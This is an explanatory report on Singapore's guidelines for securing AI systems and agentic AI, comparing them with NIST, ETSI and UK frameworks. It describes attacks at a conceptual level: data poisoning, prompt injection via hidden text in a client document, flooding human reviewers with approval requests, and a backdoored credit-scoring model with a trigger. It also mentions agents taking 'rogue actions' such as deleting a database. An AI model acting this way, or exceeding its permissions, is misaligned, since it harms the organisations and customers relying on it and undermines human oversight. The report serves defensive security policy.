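# Singapore's AI Security Guidelines: Reception and Comparison with International Frameworks

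## What do Singapore's guidelines on securing AI ask organisations to do?

Singapore's Guidelines on Securing AI Systems (the Guidelines) are official advice on protecting artificial intelligence (AI) systems from attack. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) launched them on 15 October 2024 with a longer Companion Guide of practical measures. Both are on the page *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024), and CSA intends to revise them as the field changes. An Addendum, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), covers agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and take actions through tools with limited human direction. CSA released a draft of the Addendum on 22 October 2025 and the final version on 17 June 2026.

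CSA addresses all three documents to the "system owner", the organisation that adopts and runs an AI system. System owners include firms that buy a model and build it into their own software, as well as firms that train their own. The Guidelines set out principles, and the Companion Guide lists measures that system owners can choose from. Presenters at a January meetup of OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, described the principles as "evergreen" and intended for system owners, and the measures as intended for practitioners.

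None of these documents is legally binding. CSA states that the Guidelines are not mandatory, though it "strongly" encourages system owners to consider them, and it describes the Companion Guide as "not mandatory, prescriptive, or exhaustive". The measures in the Addendum are also voluntary, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes in its summary of the final text, and some may not suit every organisation. Owners of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services, have binding duties under Singapore's Cybersecurity Act, but the AI documents create no new duties for them or for anyone else.

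### What the documents cover

The Guidelines cover cybersecurity risks to AI systems. They exclude AI safety, fairness, transparency and inclusion, as well as the misuse of AI by criminals and propagandists, for example in malware, disinformation or deepfake scams. If a bank's lending model rejects good applicants because its data set was badly chosen, the problem is out of scope, unless an outsider caused the rejections by tampering with the data. The Addendum has the same scope.

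CSA says the Guidelines also exclude cybersecurity risks that AI systems themselves introduce. This exclusion is harder to apply, because CSA also warns that AI opens a new route of attack into the wider company network it connects to. CSA concedes that some of its recommended actions overlap with the excluded subjects. A company that restricts what its chatbot can reach on the network protects both the chatbot and the network, so it would make little sense to separate the two.

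The guidelines define an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes spam filters as well as large language models.

### The two kinds of threat

CSA starts from the view that AI is software and inherits software's weaknesses, the *classical cybersecurity risks*. An AI system needs large amounts of training data and often uses models and code libraries from outside, and an attacker who compromises a supplier of any of these can reach all of that supplier's customers. Intruders can also break in through flaws in the model or in the servers it runs on. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with traffic until it stops responding, could take down a cloud provider and every business process that depends on an AI tool hosted there.

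*Adversarial machine learning* is the newer category. It consists of attacks on a model or its data that distort the model's output, extract confidential information or copy the model. CSA names four forms:

- **Data poisoning** corrupts the data from which a model learns. A spammer could feed a mail filter thousands of junk messages marked as legitimate, so that the filter learns to let similar ones through.
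- **Evasion** leaves the trained model alone and works on its input. The author of a malicious program might pad it with harmless code until a detector classes it as safe.
- **Inference** attacks probe a model to learn about the data behind it. In the variant known as membership inference, the attacker tries to establish whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training set of a hospital's model. Models often respond with more confidence to examples they have already seen, and that difference gives the record away.
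- **Extraction** copies the model itself. The attacker sends it a large number of well-chosen queries, records the answers and trains a substitute that behaves in much the same way, without ever gaining access to the original file.

CSA covers prompt injection in an annex rather than on this list. In prompt injection, someone plants text that a language model treats as an instruction, overriding its operator's instructions. The annex reproduces a matrix from MITRE ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. The matrix sorts techniques by the stage of an attack in which they are useful, from reconnaissance to final impact. Prompt injection appears under four of its fourteen stages: gaining access, keeping it, gaining higher privileges and avoiding detection.

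The annex also mixes AI-specific techniques with ordinary ones such as phishing and the use of stolen accounts. That fits CSA's repeated advice that organisations need AI security in addition to basic measures like multi-factor authentication.

### The four-step risk assessment

Because uses of AI differ so much, CSA does not prescribe one set of protections for everybody. It asks each system owner to work out its own in four steps:

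1. Conduct a risk assessment that focuses on security risks to the AI system, using either best practice or the organisation's existing risk framework.
2. Decide which risks to address first, according to their level, their likely impact and the resources available.
3. Choose and implement measures, for instance from the Companion Guide, across the life of the system.
4. Evaluate the risk that remains, and either accept it or reduce it further.

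For the first step, CSA refers readers to its earlier guides on threat modelling (the systematic search for ways to attack a system) and on risk assessment for critical information infrastructure. It also advises organisations to repeat the assessment more often than they would for conventional software. Conventional software follows fixed rules, but a machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, and new data can change that behaviour after an assessment.

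The OECD's online catalogue of national AI policies describes this process as underpinning the entire framework. That seems right, but relying on it has a drawback because the Guidelines contain no scale for scoring risks and no level above which a risk becomes unacceptable. Two companies with the same system could follow all four steps in good faith and end up with very different protections. A company with a mature risk department will know how to fill the gap, but a small firm adopting its first AI product may not.

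### Fourteen guidelines across the life cycle

CSA divides the life of an AI system into five stages and attaches fourteen guidelines to them. It expects system owners to go through the early stages several times as they refine a system. The guidelines cover the whole life cycle because hardening the model alone does not protect the data, servers and people around it.

**Planning and design** has two guidelines. Organisations should train staff, including senior leaders as well as developers, in the security risks of AI. They should also carry out a security risk assessment, which is the first of the four steps above.

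In the **development** stage, the guidelines ask the system owner to do four things. It should secure its supply chain, and it should consider security when choosing a model, since a more complex model or one trained on sensitive data brings different risks from a simple one. It should also keep track of its AI-related assets, which CSA says include prompts, logs and assessments as well as models and data. Finally, it should secure the development environment by controlling access, keeping logs and separating development systems from others.

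At **deployment**, organisations should apply the same infrastructure protections to the live system and add firewalls. They should also plan how to respond to incidents, which in CSA's examples range from a malfunctioning chatbot to disruption of critical infrastructure, and release a system only after appropriate security checks. The Guidelines do not specify these checks, but CSA's press release, *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), mentions benchmarking and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

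**Operations and maintenance** has four guidelines, two of them on monitoring. CSA suggests that owners log a system's inputs, including prompts and queries, because privacy concerns may keep an outside provider from doing so. An organisation that relies on its supplier for these logs could find after an attack that none exist. Owners should also watch outputs for signs of intrusion or data drift, the gradual divergence of real-world data from the training data. The other two guidelines call for security reviews of model updates and a channel for users to report suspected vulnerabilities.

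The only guideline for the **end of life** stage is to dispose of data and models securely. A discarded model may retain traces of confidential training data, which could leak.

CSA words some of the fourteen items more firmly than others. It tells owners to "assess and monitor" supply chain risks, but says only that they "may wish to" log inputs. None of the items is legally binding, so the difference is one of emphasis, but it indicates where CSA expects trade-offs. Logging every prompt, for example, means storing any personal information users type.

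### From principle to control

The supply chain guideline shows most clearly how a general principle leads to specific security measures, or controls. CSA defines the AI supply chain as including training data, models, software libraries and application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which one program uses another. It warns, for example, that an attacker can hide malware in a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and so deliver it to anyone who downloads the model.

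The Guidelines give several examples of controls. A system owner can require suppliers to meet its own security policies and recognised international standards. It can ask for a software bill of materials (an inventory of every component in a product) and compare the entries with public databases of known vulnerabilities. It can also check the code before running it. CSA directs system owners to the Companion Guide for further controls to consider. CSA worked with AI and cybersecurity practitioners to compile the guide's measures from industry and academia.

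The suitable controls depend on how the organisation obtains its model. A company that downloads an open model can scan the files and test them in isolation, while one that uses a commercial model through an API never sees the files and has to rely mostly on what the supplier promises and documents. The same guideline applies to both, which is the main argument for keeping the principle general and the list of controls optional. The drawback is that a customer learns rather little about what a company has done from being told that it follows the supply chain guideline.

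### What CSA drew on

In its press release, CSA lists four sources for the guidelines: the *Guidelines for secure AI system development* from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency; the "Risk Management Framework" of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); MITRE ATLAS; and OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10. CSA revised the drafts after a public consultation in the summer of 2024, partly to bring them closer to international standards.

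The NIST entry in the press release is ambiguous. It names the Risk Management Framework, which is NIST's older framework for information systems in general. Given the subject, it more likely refers to the separate AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023. CSA clearly cites another NIST document, the taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, in a footnote to its account of adversarial machine learning.

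### What the Addendum adds for AI agents

AI agents can use tools and reach data on their own, so an attacker who manipulates one may cause it to take an action, rather than just give a bad answer as an ordinary chatbot would. CSA gave this greater potential for impact as its reason for the supplement when it announced the draft in *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners In Securing Agentic AI* (2025). According to Baker McKenzie, the final text identifies two primary risks: "rogue actions", in which an agent performs unintended or harmful tasks, and the disclosure of sensitive data after an attacker manipulates the agent.

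The first of these does not fit neatly within the Addendum's scope, because CSA excludes safety from the Addendum, as it does from the Guidelines. An agent can do something harmful because an attacker tricked it, which is a security failure, or because it misunderstood its task, which most people would call a safety failure. A control such as human approval before an important action protects against both, and an organisation that discovers an agent has deleted a database may not know at first which kind of failure caused it.

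The Addendum keeps the life-cycle approach and extends the risk assessment. The system owner considers how much autonomy the system has, maps the agent's workflow to find points an attacker could exploit, identifies the risks of each of the agent's capabilities, and then selects controls to match. CSA illustrates the method with cases at different levels of autonomy, including a coding assistant, an automated client onboarding system and an automated fraud detection system.

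Client onboarding shows why the mapping is useful. Suppose a bank's agent reads a new client's documents, looks the client up in outside databases and opens an account. A document could contain hidden text that the agent treats as an instruction. A database could return a false record. The tool that opens accounts could have more permissions than it needs, which would let a manipulated agent alter existing accounts. Each weakness needs a different control. The bank would need to validate the uploaded documents, check the databases and restrict the tool's permissions, perhaps with a member of staff approving each new account.

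The map would look different for the other cases. Attackers can reach a coding assistant through the code and packages it reads, and the damage depends on which commands it can run. In fraud detection, the attacker may want the agent to do nothing while a payment goes through.

Many organisations will rent an agent as an online service and will be unable to change how it works internally. Baker McKenzie says the exercise has a more modest use for them. It helps them raise specific security concerns with the vendor and ask for either a remedy or details of the controls already in place.

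## How did companies, lawyers and other governments respond?

There is little public record of how people responded to CSA's documents. CSA gave a short account of its 2024 consultation, and two organisations posted their full comments on the 2025 draft of the Addendum. Both supported the draft and mostly asked for more detail. Law firms have written about the documents several times, largely to summarise them for clients.

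### The 2024 consultation

CSA announced the first consultation on 31 July 2024 in *Public Consultation on Securing AI Systems* (2024) and closed it on 15 September. It received 28 submissions from AI and technology companies, cybersecurity firms and professional associations, according to its launch announcement. The announcement doesn't name the respondents or link to their submissions, so readers can't tell from it how many came from each group or whether anyone objected to the drafts.

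The list of respondents is also a little odd, given that the documents are addressed to system owners. Technology and cybersecurity firms own AI systems, but they also sell them or sell protection for them. Hospitals, retailers and manufacturers that only buy AI products do not appear as a group, although professional associations may have spoken for some of them.

CSA says the feedback led to clearer advice on how to secure AI and closer alignment with international standards, but it gives no examples of either. It published the final documents 30 days after the consultation closed, which was enough time to reword passages and add references but probably not to rethink the approach.

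One known respondent is the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for software companies. Its web notice *Singapore*, dated 20 September 2024, records that it filed comments.

### Two letters on the draft Addendum

More is known about the second consultation, which ran from 22 October to the end of December 2025. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore (AmChamSG) wrote to CSA's chief executive, David Koh, on 30 December. The chamber's members represent nearly 650 companies, and many American firms run their Asian business from Singapore. The American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike filed its comments on 31 December.

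AmChamSG's *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025) begins by welcoming CSA's explicit confirmation that the Addendum was an informational supplement and not a mandatory document. The chamber called the risk-based approach "appropriate and necessary" for a technology that is still changing, and praised the case studies and the mapping of workflows. CrowdStrike's *Request for Comment Response* (2025) is equally positive, praising the draft's focus on what an agent can do, its levels of autonomy and its use of OWASP's list of threats to agents.

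This praise is less reliable because several companies helped write CSA's documents, and a company is unlikely to publicly attack a text it contributed to. Neither AmChamSG nor CrowdStrike mentions having worked on the draft, but both say they want to keep working with CSA. Their requests are more informative than their compliments because they indicate where companies expected trouble following the advice.

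### Tracing tainted data

AmChamSG singled out taint tracing as one of the draft's useful additions, and then asked CSA how companies were supposed to do it.

Taint tracing follows untrusted data through a system. The software labels data from an untrusted source as tainted and passes the label on to anything derived from it. When labelled data reaches a sensitive tool, the software blocks the action or requires a check. For the bank's onboarding agent, the software would label the new client's uploaded document and the details the agent extracts from it, then require a check before the agent opens the account.

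This is harder with a language model than with conventional code, because the model processes its operator's instructions and the untrusted document together, and nobody can reliably tell which parts of its answer came from which. A cautious system therefore has to label the whole answer as tainted. After a few steps, nearly everything the agent does may carry that label, which makes the label much less useful.

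AmChamSG asked for specific mechanisms that would not force companies to build "entirely new, resource-intensive systems". It asked which controls CSA expected companies to use to detect tainted data and trace it over a system's life, and how much weight to give those controls compared with others. It also asked for advice on which sources to trust and which operations are critical, since the answers differ by industry and company size.

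The chamber suggested that companies could use their supply chain policies to identify the relevant workflows, and set trust boundaries using an existing trust framework or data classification (sorting data into categories such as public and confidential). This would take little extra work, since many large companies already classify their data. But classification schemes usually record how sensitive data is, whereas taint tracing depends on how trustworthy it is. A public web page, for example, is not sensitive, but it is an obvious place for an attacker to hide instructions for an agent.

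On the same problem, CrowdStrike argued that taint tracing and continuous monitoring depend on good records of what agents do, and that these are much easier to obtain when a company gathers its security data in one place. It asked CSA to recognise such "unified data layers" in the Addendum. That may well be sound engineering, but CrowdStrike sells a security platform, and its solution is close to the kind of purchase that AmChamSG's members hoped to avoid.

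### Human oversight of fast agents

The draft called for "adequate human oversight" in response to a threat that OWASP calls Overwhelming Human in the Loop, in which a reviewer gets so many approval requests, or such complicated ones, that they start approving them without checking properly. An attacker can cause this deliberately by making an agent produce many harmless requests with a harmful one among them.

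AmChamSG agreed with the goal but asked what "adequate" meant, particularly when an agent's decision cannot be reversed. It also asked how people could oversee agents that make decisions much faster than a person can read them. These are fair questions, because adding more human approval, the obvious remedy for an unsafe agent, makes the oversight problem worse. A company that requires sign-off for every action will either lose the speed it bought the agent for or teach its staff to approve actions without checking them.

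The chamber suggested that CSA include examples of how to reduce the risk, such as regular penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system), especially after changes to an application. Such tests could reveal a lot if they covered the reviewers as well as the software. For example, testers could add a harmful request to a busy queue and see whether anyone stopped it.

CrowdStrike gave a partial answer from its own field, describing a security operations centre (the team that watches a company's systems for attacks) in which specialised agents investigate and sort alerts under the command of human analysts. The organisation decides in advance when and how an agent may act on its own. Analysts spend less time on individual steps and more on supervising groups of agents, which CrowdStrike said would require new training and clear accountability for what the agents do.

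Setting limits in advance reduces the number of approvals, but somebody still has to make the difficult decision earlier about which actions are safe enough to automate. That is roughly what AmChamSG was asking CSA to explain. CrowdStrike also asked CSA to recognise the model as an exemplar, which would have been a commercially valuable endorsement.

### Existing standards and certificates

Both organisations wanted the Addendum to connect with standards companies already use. For a multinational, this is largely a matter of cost, because each country with its own requirements adds another set of documents to maintain.

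AmChamSG asked CSA to refer to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects, and keep reviewing and improving how it manages AI. An outside auditor can certify that it meets these requirements. The chamber acknowledged that the Companion Guide already dealt with governance, but argued that citing the standard would give companies a globally recognised benchmark and make their records of agent deployments more consistent.

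A reference of this kind would be easy for CSA to add but would do little for security by itself, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management in general and certification does not establish that a particular agent can resist prompt injection. CrowdStrike more broadly encouraged CSA to keep aligning the Addendum with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and relevant ISO/IEC standards.

AmChamSG also asked for practical guidance on how security advice fits with privacy law, since agents that handle customer records are subject to both. It proposed that CSA either align its advice with existing "cyber trust certifications", rather than set new requirements for agents, or publish material on the personal data risks specific to agents. CrowdStrike wanted CSA to give more prominence to the draft's existing link to guidelines from Singapore's data protection regulator.

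### Requests from CrowdStrike alone

CrowdStrike also asked for several things that AmChamSG did not mention. The most consequential was a baseline set of controls, with an optional "enhanced" tier for agents that have more autonomy or could do more damage. This would probably be very helpful to a small firm faced with a long catalogue and no scoring system. But customers, insurers and auditors tend to treat an official baseline as the minimum for any competent company, so it could erode the voluntary status that AmChamSG was pleased to see confirmed.

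CrowdStrike's second request was for more guidance for companies that rent agents as an online service. The draft accepted that these customers may be unable to trace tainted data or do threat modelling inside the product. It advised them to ask the vendor better questions, test the system by attacking it, and refer any remaining risk to someone with the authority to accept it. CrowdStrike asked for the guidance to include a short checklist of what to expect from a provider, and examples of which controls are mainly the responsibility of the vendor and which of the customer. Monitoring is a good example, since the vendor holds the records of what an agent does.

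The company recommended that those records show which agent used which tool, through which connection, at what level of autonomy and with whose approval. It also wanted system owners to protect the software that coordinates agents, because an attacker who controls it may not need to manipulate any single agent. For riskier systems, it proposed that CSA work with others on a reference architecture, a model design that companies could adapt.

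Some of CrowdStrike's other suggestions would have widened the Addendum's scope. It wanted CSA to discuss using AI for cyber defence and to flag attackers' use of agents, for example to scan networks for weaknesses at high speed. CSA's Guidelines do not cover the criminal misuse of AI. The company also asked CSA to mention "AI Detection and Response", an emerging category of security product, while recommending that the core guidance remain neutral between products.

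### From draft to final text

CSA released the final Addendum about five and a half months after the consultation closed. Baker McKenzie reports that CSA developed it with industry, government and international partners.

The measures in the final text are still voluntary, which is the feature AmChamSG welcomed most. The final text also still has the risk-based approach, the mapping of workflows and the case studies. All of these were already in the draft, so keeping them is no evidence that the letter had any effect.

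The advice on rented agents also changed little. In the draft, CSA suggested using the framework to ask vendors better questions, and Baker McKenzie describes much the same use for the final version. This is less than the checklist and division of responsibilities that CrowdStrike proposed.

These continuities leave open whether CSA met AmChamSG's four main requests. Each would have needed new material:

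- **Taint tracing:** a method that a company could run on the systems it already has.
- **Human oversight:** some test of what counts as adequate, at least for actions that cannot be reversed.
- **Certification:** an explanation of how the advice on personal data relates to existing certificates.
- **ISO/IEC 42001:** a reference to the standard.

Even a clear match between a request and the final text would not prove that the letter caused the change. For example, AmChamSG and CrowdStrike both brought up international standards, but CSA had already listed alignment with such standards as an outcome of its 2024 consultation.

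### Law firms and researchers

Law firms followed each stage, usually with a short note to clients. Rajah & Tann Asia, a Singapore-based network of law firms, summarised the 2024 drafts in *Public Consultation on Proposed Guidelines to Secure AI Systems*. Baker McKenzie described the secure-by-design approach in *Singapore* and told readers that the Companion Guide was not mandatory. The American firm Alston & Bird covered the final Guidelines in *Singapore Cybersecurity Agency Publishes Guidelines on Securing AI Systems*. It attributed the case for a proactive approach to CSA and did not argue for it independently.

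Some of the notes follow their source very closely. The Malaysian firm Rahmat Lim covered the drafts in *CSA seeks comments on draft guidelines and companion guide on securing AI* (2024) and the Addendum in *CSA publishes addendum to guidelines and companion guide on securing AI systems* (2026). The later note explains how the Guidelines differ from the Companion Guide in almost exactly the same words as CSA's web page.

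The lawyers' judgements are mild. In *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*, Rajah & Tann Asia identifies oversight and accountability as the areas where agents bring particular risk. Baker McKenzie's advice on questioning vendors is more practical. The notes are good evidence that law firms thought their clients should know about the documents, but they offer little evidence that the advice works, since that is a technical question client notes are not meant to answer.

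Research that CSA took part in cannot settle that question either. On 23 October 2025, the day after the draft Addendum came out, CSA and FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, published *Securing Agentic AI: A Discussion Paper*. They argue that attackers already exploit the autonomy of agents. This supports CSA's reasons for writing an Addendum, but the paper is not an outside assessment because CSA co-wrote it. Evidence would be more persuasive if it came from security practitioners who had applied the controls to a working agent and measured how many attacks still succeeded.

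### Use by other governments

The UK government's implementation guide for its code of practice on AI cybersecurity lists CSA's documents as a reference, which is the clearest sign of foreign interest.

The listing does not show whether the British drafters took a particular control from Singapore or merely pointed readers to a similar document. CSA had itself drawn on earlier guidelines from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart, so similarities between the British and Singaporean texts may come from a shared earlier source.

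CSA worked with international partners on the Addendum, but that does not show that foreign governments have adopted the documents. A government that adopted them would do more than cite them. For example, it might tell its own agencies to follow them or accept them as evidence that a supplier had met its requirements.

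## How do the guidelines compare with guidance from NIST, ETSI and other national agencies?

CSA gives much the same advice as American, British and European bodies. They all tell organisations to assess risks, protect data and models, check suppliers, test a system before release and monitor it afterwards. They differ more in how precise their advice is, whom they make responsible for each task, and whether an outsider could check the result.

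### The 2023 joint guidelines

Much of the similarity comes from the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in November 2023. Agencies from more than a dozen other countries, including CSA, co-signed them. The joint guidelines are voluntary and mainly address providers of AI systems, including companies that build products on someone else's model. They cover four stages: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

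CSA kept this structure but wrote instead for organisations that adopt AI systems and may have no AI developers of their own. It also added a fifth stage for disposing of data and models. Some headings barely changed. "Secure your supply chain" became "Secure the supply chain", and both documents advise organisations to "identify, track and protect" assets.

### From a British code to a European standard

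In January 2025, the UK government turned the same material into a more formal document, a voluntary code of practice on AI cybersecurity with thirteen principles. It intended the code to become the basis of a global standard from ETSI, a European standards body. It also commissioned the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos. The guide works through scenarios such as a retailer's chatbot and a fraud detection system built on an open model.

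In April 2025, ETSI published TS 104 223, a technical specification based on the British code. A revised version became a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December. In *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the trade association techUK traces the standard to both the code and the 2023 joint guidelines, so CSA and ETSI partly drew on the same source.

A European Standard has more standing than a technical specification because national standards organisations vote on it, as SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* notes. Those organisations had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse EN 304 223 as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting one. These duties apply only to standards bodies, so a company can ignore the standard unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires it to comply.

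ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the full text of EN 304 223, has thirteen principles across five phases. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported 72 separately trackable items in the earlier specification. Most of the principles closely match one of CSA's fourteen guidelines. The last principle, "Ensure proper data and model disposal", has the same title as CSA's last guideline.

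CSA published that wording first, and the 2023 joint guidelines had no end-of-life stage, so the British drafters may have taken it from Singapore. They could also have got the idea from another source, such as the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which has a retirement stage. ETSI maps its own final phase to that stage.

#### Who has to do what

For nearly every principle, ETSI says who is primarily responsible. *Developers* create or adapt a model or system. *System operators* deploy it in their own infrastructure or maintain it. *Data custodians* control permissions for the data and look after its integrity. One company can have several roles. For example, a business that builds a model and then uses it is both a developer and a system operator.

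CSA's "system owner" can cover all three roles. This is simpler for a small company, but it gives suppliers no tasks of their own, and CSA reaches them only through their customers. ETSI's division is more useful when a problem involves two companies. A developer that finds a threat it cannot fix must tell the system operators, who must then tell the people who use the system.

ETSI also defines *end-users* and *affected entities*, but the second definition probably contains a drafting error. It covers people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or the decisions based on them. Read literally, that excludes someone who never uses a bank's scoring software but is refused a loan because of it, even though such a person seems an obvious affected entity.

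#### How firm "shall" is

In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An organisation that claims to conform to EN 304 223 has to meet every applicable "shall" provision. The difference from CSA's guidelines is clearest on logging. CSA says system owners "may wish to" monitor and log inputs, whereas ETSI says system operators "shall log system and user actions". But ETSI uses only "should" for analysing those logs for signs of an attack.

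Some of ETSI's "shall" requirements leave room for judgment. System operators shall apply controls to the risks they identify, but they may consider cost and follow their own risk tolerance. Training material shall be "regularly reviewed", which Sotiropoulos takes to mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. Two banks could therefore both conform and have quite different protections, which is also true of CSA's four-step risk assessment. But ETSI's approach has the advantage of requiring both banks to have an inventory of assets, a threat analysis and an incident plan, which an assessor could ask to see.

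ETSI's companion specification, TS 104 216, explains how to evaluate systems against the ETSI standard. The Guidelines contain no equivalent test. The British guide does not have one either, because Sotiropoulos left verification to standards bodies and the certification industry.

### NIST's general framework

NIST's best-known AI document, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), has a much wider scope than CSA's guidelines. It is voluntary guidance for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. Security, paired with resilience, is one of the seven characteristics it lists for a trustworthy system. The system should also be safe, accurate and dependable, transparent and accountable, fair, and protective of privacy. People should be able to understand how it reached a result and what the result means.

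CSA's guidelines cover only security in any depth. Under NIST's framework, a bank should also check its lending model for bias that no attacker caused, which CSA's guidelines leave out.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern** puts policies, training and accountable people in place, including policies for software and data from other companies. It applies throughout the other three.
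- **Map** establishes what the system is for, whom it could affect and which components come from outside. At the end of it, the organisation should know enough to decide whether to go ahead at all.
- **Measure** tests the system for the trustworthy characteristics, before deployment and regularly afterwards.
- **Manage** decides which risks to treat first, responds to them, and includes ways to switch off a system that misbehaves.

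Each function in NIST's framework is divided into categories and subcategories. Only one subcategory mentions security by name, and it calls for the organisation to evaluate and document the system's security and resilience. That is a sensible outcome, but it gives an engineer even less to work with than CSA's guidelines do. NIST says the actions are not a checklist, and an organisation may choose which to apply.

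NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework*. In July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which affects the security advice. NIST's page for the framework also lists an April 2026 concept note for a version for operators of critical infrastructure.

### NIST's work on AI security

CSA's guidelines are better compared with a group of more technical NIST documents, of which one is finished and the others are still drafts. In October 2026, following a presidential order of 29 September, NIST began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its project names, but it left documents it had already issued unchanged.

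#### The taxonomy of attacks

The finished document is a catalogue of attacks and defences. CSA cites the 2023 edition, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) have since updated in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They separate predictive systems, such as a credit scorer, from generative ones, such as a chatbot. They then sort attacks by the attacker's goal: making the system unavailable, corrupting its output or extracting private information. For generative systems they add a fourth goal, bypassing restrictions on misuse.

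The index is more detailed than CSA's four forms of attack. For predictive systems alone, it separates several kinds of poisoning, including attacks that make a model fail generally, change its answers for chosen targets, or plant a hidden trigger. A bank needs to know which kind it faces, because ordinary accuracy tests would reveal general failure but probably not a hidden trigger.

Vassilev and colleagues also acknowledge limits to the defences. Scanning a model's files for known vulnerabilities helps with some supply chain risks but does not reliably detect a poisoned model. The catalogue is meant to provide a common vocabulary. It does not create legal duties or set the level of risk an organisation should accept.

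#### The cybersecurity profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a widely used general guide to managing cyber risk, and a *profile* adapts it to a particular subject. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) is a preliminary draft with three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI.

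CSA's Guidelines cover only the first of these. The other two are close to what CrowdStrike asked CSA to add to its Addendum. A security team may find it convenient to have all three in one document, but the draft is much longer than CSA's main text, and a company that only wants to protect a model has to pick out the relevant parts.

The comment period closed on 30 January 2026. At a workshop that month, participants raised the need for consistent terms and a profile that stays stable over time, according to NIST's summary. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* project page lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

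#### The control overlays

NIST's most specific AI security documents are its control overlays, which build on SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. An *overlay* selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists five planned use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for developers.

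An outline from NIST (2026) for predictive AI shows the format. Each entry names a control, the stage of the system's life when it applies, any changes needed for AI, and the relevant attack in the taxonomy. For instance, "least privilege" means giving users, services, models and data pipelines only the access they need. A security engineer could look up the control that addresses a particular attack and hand it to a colleague to implement.

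NIST's guidance can be hard for small companies to use because it assumes that the organisation already runs a cybersecurity programme and has put in place NIST's standard controls for moderate-impact systems. CSA also tells system owners to use its Guidelines alongside ordinary security practice, but it does not assume a particular set of controls.

The overlays are also late. NIST planned to publish the first drafts for public comment by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June. When it updated the project page on 20 October, the latest overlay text listed was still the January outline. NIST aimed to complete the series in 2027, if resources allowed. Even then, private organisations will be free to use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like, NIST said when it announced the project.

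### Other national advice, and agents

*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which American agencies issued in April 2024 with partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, is for organisations that run AI systems somebody else developed. Its audience is much like CSA's system owners, but its advice is more technical. For example, it tells organisations to inspect an imported model in a secure, separate environment before using it in their own network.

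Japan took nearly the opposite approach. Its *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two ministries first published in April 2024, address developers, providers and business users together. Security is one of their ten principles, alongside others such as fairness and transparency. They are voluntary, like CSA's Guidelines, but their scope is closer to that of NIST's general framework.

CSA is ahead of both NIST and ETSI on agents. It has a finished Addendum on them, while NIST has put its volume on agents last in its planned series. EN 304 223 has no section on agents, although some of its general rules would help. Under one of them, an AI system should get only the permissions it needs on other systems, and somebody should assess the risk of granting them. That would limit the bank's onboarding agent, but the bank would still need guidance on how to map the agent's workflow and when a person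 should approve an action, both of which CSA covers.

### The documents side by side

| Document | Main readers | Risks covered | How specific | Legal force | Can anyone check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA's Guidelines and Companion Guide | System owners | Cybersecurity risks to AI systems | Broad guidelines with a menu of optional controls | None | No set test |
| 2023 joint guidelines | Mainly providers of AI systems | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Advice for each stage | None | No set test |
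| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Anyone who designs, deploys or uses AI | All AI risks, including security | Broad outcomes | None | No pass mark; organisations keep their own records |
| NIST's overlays (unfinished) | Organisations with an existing security programme | Security risks specific to each type of AI | Individual controls, linked to attacks | None for private organisations | Probably, one control at a time |
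| ETSI's EN 304 223 | Developers, system operators and data custodians | Cybersecurity of AI models and systems | Requirements and recommendations for each role | None, unless a law or contract applies it | Yes, with TS 104 216 |

### A credit-scoring model that may be compromised

Suppose a Singapore bank buys a credit-scoring system from a vendor, which built it on a model from a third company. Somebody planted a backdoor in that model before the vendor received it. The backdoor gives an excellent score to any loan application with one odd combination of details, such as a particular employer code and a request for exactly $18,850, and leaves all other scores normal. The bank tests the system on 50,000 old applications and finds nothing wrong, because none of them has that combination.

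CSA would have the bank start with a risk assessment, which should identify the outside model as a concern. The bank should then assess and monitor its supply chain and make sure the vendor follows recognised standards or the risk is managed in some other way. It should also consider checking the code and asking for an inventory of components. After launch, it should watch for strange outputs.

The bank would decide what evidence to keep. A careful bank would have a written risk assessment, the vendor's answers and a record of who accepted the remaining risk, but a less careful one might have only a one-page statement that it had considered the Guidelines. The Guidelines would give an outsider no basis for calling that inadequate.

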